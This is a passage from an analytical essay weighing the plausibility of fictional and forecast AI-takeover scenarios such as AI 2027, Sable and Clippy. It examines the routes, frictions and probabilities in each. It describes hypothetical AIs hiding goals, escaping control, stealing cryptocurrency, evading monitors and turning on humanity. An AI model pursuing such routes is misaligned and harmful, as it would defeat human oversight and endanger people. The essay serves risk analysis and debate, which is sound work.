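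The usual reply is that this method can make almost anything look impossible. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the mistake as listing many stages to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a tiny number. *The multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Nate Silver's forecast, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of 1.6%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass each stage if he had already passed the earlier ones.

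The steps in *AI 2027* are related in the same way. An AI that does research better than any human is more likely to be able to deceive a committee or plan a factory. If the first step has a 5% chance, but each success raises the chance of the next step to 50%, the chance of all the steps happening is 1 in 2,560. That is still small, but 10 million times Marcus's figure.

Marcus also treats a late step much like a failed one. He writes that if any long shot happens late, the whole timeline moves back, and if any never happens, the scenario fails. A late step would make the date in *AI 2027* wrong, but not necessarily its ending. For example, Marcus doubted that AI would be a great help to AI researchers by the end of 2025. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it was a considerable help by October 2026, so this step was less than a year late.

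Marcus makes a stronger point when he warns that a vivid story seems more likely than it is. Each added detail can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true, yet it makes the story easier to imagine. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* admits this and says the biggest risk of writing a scenario may be relying on it too much. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) similarly warns that government planners who work from a single scenario may never revise their first estimate of a risk. Marcus's low estimate is therefore a fair criticism of anyone who expects events to follow *AI 2027* exactly, but it doesn't measure the likelihood of a takeover by some other path.

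### Many routes and shared steps

Defenders rely heavily on those other paths. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Sable had many options and that they picked one arbitrarily for their story. They would have liked to write ten stories, or a hundred, and they sketch three other beginnings. In the first, researchers discover how to make AI learn throughout its life. In the second, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, AI spreads gradually through the economy without any breakthrough, until the AIs could cut humanity out if they acted together.

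MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the same reasoning to ability. It argues that an AI able to do science would have many advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical skill, and that any one of these could be enough for the AI to outperform people quickly. Branwen used a version of this defense against the cryptography researcher who doubted that Clippy could train over the internet. Branwen replied that Clippy doesn't have to train the way the researcher imagines, because any method that works once, anywhere, is enough.

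Omitting a friction from a scenario may matter little if the AI has several independent routes to its goal. Suppose it has five, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If an omitted friction completely blocks one route, that chance falls only to 59%.

Now suppose that every route also has to pass through one shared step, which has a 20% chance of success. The total is 0.2 × 0.67, or 13%. In general, if there are *n* routes that each work with probability *p*, and a shared step that works with probability *s*, the chance of success is

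*s*(1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*).

Adding more routes hardly helps here, because the total chance cannot exceed 20% even with infinitely many. Doubling the chance of passing the shared step would raise the total from 13% to 27%.

Even if identity checks at cloud companies always worked, they would undermine only one of the three stories. Clippy has to get past them to rent GPUs, but Sable can use diverted machines, and Agent-4 starts inside a data center.

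The shortage of GPUs for rent affects every route in which an AI raises money to rent them, whether it sells films, does freelance work, trades stocks, steals cryptocurrency or commits bank fraud. A route is separate from these only if the AI can get compute without buying it.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a long list of routes can also mislead, in the opposite direction from Marcus's list of steps. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works. But it is hard to tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance when nobody has tried the route, and at 1% each the combined chance is under 10%.

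#### Failed attempts and second chances

The 67% figure assumes that failing on one route doesn't make an AI less likely to succeed on the next. *The bullseye framework*, an argument against AI doom, assumes instead that an AI that attacks before it is strong enough will lose, and that people will learn what it tried and monitor other AIs more closely. If an AI tries its five routes one after another, and each failure carries a 50% chance of permanent shutdown, its chance of success falls from 67% to 33%.

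At those odds, an AI might decide not to try. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over easily, and without that assumption an AI faces more complicated trade-offs. In the competing-AIs scenario, for example, Agent-4 puts its chance of a takeover at 10% and makes a deal instead. Frictions can therefore reduce the risk even if a determined AI could overcome them.

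On the other hand, a shared step might not stay difficult. Developers will keep building new AIs, and if each of five generations had an independent 20% chance of getting past the step, the chance that at least one would succeed is again 67%. The step could also become easier as people build more data centers and robots for their own use. The odds could rise or fall over time, depending on whether people learn from each failure faster than conditions improve for the next AI.

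How much a shared step weakens the defense also depends on how confident the defender is. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that outcome depended on three independent shared steps, each would need a probability of about 99.8%. Serious doubt about any one of them would be enough to refute the 99.5% figure, but not an estimate of 13%. Kraus writes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

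### How far intelligence can replace time

An online critic argues that Cotra, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky write their takeover stories as if the number and intelligence of researchers determined the speed of science. The critic says that scientists now publish more than 100 times as many papers a year as they did about 70 years ago, but scientific and economic progress has not obviously accelerated. New weapons are also slow to build. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, because engineers need special materials, repeated tests and skills they can learn only by doing the work.

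The critic also rejects an example the other side often uses, the program AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level in about a day. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself, but scientific research has no equivalent of self-play.

A reply to this critique grants that numbers and intelligence are not everything, but points to industries where prices fall predictably as companies invest more, and to AlphaFold's success with proteins. It also compares a superintelligence to a speedrunner, a player who tries to finish a video game as fast as possible. Speedrunners are much faster than ordinary good players, even without exploiting bugs, because they know exactly what to do. A superintelligence might similarly start with better hypotheses, choose more informative experiments and need far fewer of them. This would have to work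 for only one of several powerful technologies, such as nanotechnology, fusion or bioengineering.

The speedrunner comparison supports only part of this claim. Speedrunners know what to do because they or others have already played the game hundreds of times. The comparison therefore suggests that an AI could build a known type of factory much faster than people do. It is weaker evidence that an AI could invent a molecular machine with hardly any experiments, because nobody has done that before. The separate technologies also partly depend on the same step. At least one of them requires the AI to replace most of the laboratory work with thought, and the same limits on simulation might apply to several.

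The critique applies much more strongly to Yudkowsky's one-week route to molecular machines than to *AI 2027*. Research in *AI 2027* speeds up far less than the number of researchers grows, so Kokotajlo and his coauthors evidently agree that more and smarter researchers are not enough.

The two sides also disagree about whether an AI could win people's help. The critic doubts that an AI could inspire loyalty through text and video as Napoleon did in person, and notes that a human front man might betray it and a government might freeze its money. The other side replies that many people in history have ruled from behind a throne, and that AIs already learn about people from the whole internet and from millions of conversations. Neither side gives evidence about how many helpers an AI could recruit and keep. An AI could withstand thousands of rejections if it needed only one accomplice, but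 not if it needed people to run its power plants.

The reply gives an estimate of one day to five years for getting from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots, and a guess that the critic might say three to ten years. The ranges overlap, so the two sides may disagree less about science than they appear to. The difference between a day and three years still matters a great deal if people would use the extra time.

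### Who uses the delay

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe, because any mistake will be fatal once the AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, see no reason to expect such a sharp threshold. They compare AI with Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily conquer the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar stage between harmless and unstoppable, when people will be able to notice and correct problems.

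Barnett and colleagues mostly discuss whether AIs will have bad goals, not how they would get resources. But friction in the resource snowball would partly determine how long the middle stage lasts. At Prometheus's original rate, an AI with $1 million would have $1 billion after 80 hours, and no government could pass a law in that time. If its money doubled every two months, reaching $1 billion would take 20 months.

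Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if people tried to enslave young dragons, it would not matter much whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because the adults would all turn on their owners together. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can learn anything from animals that do not exist. The comparison does identify a real problem, though, which is that more time does not help people who have no idea that anything is wrong.

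Whether people discover a takeover attempt depends on where the AI is. An escaped AI can hide its goals, but it has more trouble hiding its growth. An AI inside a company doesn't have to hide its growth, because its owners see higher revenue and faster research and buy it more GPUs. Slow growth therefore gives people a much better chance against an escaped AI like Clippy than against one inside a company, like Agent-4.

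Kraus points to places where people could have stopped Sable. Its developer could have taken the warning seriously when Sable began to reason in a language researchers could not read, or could have protected the model file better. Cheap, fast AI models could have checked Sable's messages for signs of a plot. Kraus also finds it implausible that the rest of the world changes so little. In the book, hundreds of companies adopt Sable without asking questions, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Yudkowsky and Soares answer on their website that humanity is not good at responding to shocks.

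Events in 2026 support Kraus's view that people would react, but not that they would react quickly. Regulators made inquiries after AI agents broke into other companies' systems, but the public did not learn of one May incident until September. If people react that slowly, a friction that delayed an AI by a week would be almost useless, though a two-year delay could be decisive.

The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, an AI at a national laboratory notices strange data on Monday and advises its managers to push the "big red button". The managers do not have the authority, so they rerun the analysis to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the laboratory's computer before they finish. Two more days after the warning might have changed the ending, while an extra week before Clippy's escape would have changed nothing.

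People also have to know which route to block. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) observes that a measure against one kind of disaster can make another more likely. For example, restricting the best models to a few trusted organizations gives more control over the technology but also concentrates power. The restriction would hinder Ånestrand's rogue AIs, which depend on models that anyone can download, but it would do nothing to stop Agent-4 and would leave it with fewer rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares can treat the route as arbitrary because they want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but its details matter to someone choosing among narrower measures.

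### Four questions about an omission

Four questions help to decide whether a missing friction is serious.

1. Does every route meet it? If not, the AI can take another route.
2. Does it limit the pace? A wait for one resource costs nothing if the AI has to wait longer for another anyway.
3. Does it last longer than people need to notice the AI and respond?
4. Could the AI do without the resource?

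A friction matters most when the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no. The table applies the questions to two things that Branwen leaves out of Clippy's story.

| Question | The cost of selling and laundering stolen coins | The time needed to build machines that replace human workers |
|---|---|---|
| Does every route meet it? | No, only routes that use stolen cryptocurrency | Yes, if the AI wants to survive without people |
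| Does it limit the pace? | No, the supply of GPUs is a tighter limit | Yes, building factories is one of its longest delays |
| Does it outlast the human response? | No, companies froze under 4% of the money from the Bybit theft | Yes, people begin to shut down the internet within a week |
| Could the AI do without the resource? | Yes, it can hijack devices instead | No, its hardware needs power and repairs |

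The first omission is harmless. If Clippy lost half its money in the sale, it could steal twice as much, and in the story it does commit a second theft.

The second omission troubled several readers. In the comments under *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, one asked what Clippy does after taking over the internet, since making almost anything new requires factories and physical labor. The reader thought a patient AI could order special equipment and wait a month for delivery. Clippy acts openly instead, which gives people a substantial chance to panic and switch everything off. Branwen says that Clippy starts to manufacture its own hardware but doesn't say where or with what equipment.

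Another reader argued that people could shut down internet exchanges and major data centers within minutes, and that power plants would soon stop once people began to die. Branwen replied that this reader had forgotten Clippy's weapons, that satellite internet is hard to shut down, and that computers alone need much less electricity than a whole civilization. The reader then agreed that Clippy could kill everyone but doubted that it could keep itself running afterward. The reader argued that it would have to rebuild mining, industry and power generation from rubble with only the robots that already existed, and that a solar storm could destroy it at any time.

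Branwen's reply answers the third question better but the fourth worse. An attack on humanity removes the people who might respond, but also the people who run the power plants. Clippy would avoid this problem only if its tiny machines could take over nearly all physical work at once, so the last part of the story depends on nanotechnology much more than the first part depends on cryptocurrency.

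How much a friction matters depends on the scenario. *AI 2027* leaves out the time needed to build chip factories, but people willingly help Agent-5 in the two years before it attacks. As long as they suspect nothing, they won't use the delay to respond, and the AI could wait until 2032 or 2035. The omission therefore undermines the forecast's dates but barely affects its ending.

### Whether any evidence could refute the stories

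Branwen has an answer for every objection. If scattered GPUs are too slow, Clippy can seize a supercomputer, and if governments shut down the internet, it can use satellites. One reader thought the story was meant to show that nearly every objection to AI becoming unsafe fails, and that it does show this. A skeptic could fairly ask what would count as a successful objection.

Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory explains events only after they happen and never makes clear predictions in advance. A commenter on their essay replied that some dangerous behavior may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so people have to judge it by logic before they can observe it. That is reasonable, but logic about future systems still needs premises, and evidence can bear on those now. Premises about resources are easier to check than premises about goals, because people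 can count GPUs and robots and measure the earnings of AI agents, but nobody can directly observe a future AI's goals.

An author can reasonably change an AI's plan to meet an objection, since a real AI would change its plans too. But a new plan brings its own frictions, and the author has to keep all the changes in the same scenario. Clippy could get around the GPU shortage by renting half a million machines for 15 days, or avoid detection by finishing within a week, but it cannot do both. A defender who answers each objection with a different plan may have no single plan that overcomes all the obstacles.

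The AI Futures Project has a good way to catch such omissions. It recommends that people who propose an AI policy write a detailed scenario in which the policy works, and keep asking "what happens next, and is the world in equilibrium?" The world is in equilibrium if everyone is already doing what serves them best, given what everyone else is doing. In the project's own draft, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before AI could outperform the best programmers. The writers then realized that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its promise, because much of the necessary technology did not exist, so they added a crash program to develop it.

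The same test is useful for takeover stories. Tegmark's story fails it because no rival copies the Omega Team's very profitable business, and Branwen's fails because sellers don't raise their prices when one customer tries to rent every GPU in the world. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's piece objected that governments often act on impulse rather than interest. That is a good reason not to expect equilibrium everywhere, but an author whose story depends on a company ignoring easy profits or a government ignoring an obvious threat should at least explain why.

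Including such details also makes a story easier to refute. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*, the forecasters stand by their prediction that only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, even though AI will be a capable hacker by then. They note that climate change had recently scored 1%. If the figure turns out to be 30%, they will have underestimated the public reaction, one of the most important frictions. Ånestrand's forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026 has already failed.

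A failed forecast like Ånestrand's refutes only one scenario at one speed. Defenders of the broader claim that some route will work can still turn to another route or a later date. Evidence about steps the routes share is harder for them to avoid. If highly capable AIs spent ten years unable to run a chip factory without thousands of people, or if governments repeatedly found and removed rogue AIs before they could grow, every scenario in which an AI breaks away from humanity would become less likely. Robots that could repair one another and build new factories would make all of those scenarios more likely.

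The same test should apply to the critics' arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and say that such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. A critic who thinks a GPU shortage would stop Clippy, for example, has to say what happens a year later, when the world may have three times as many GPUs.
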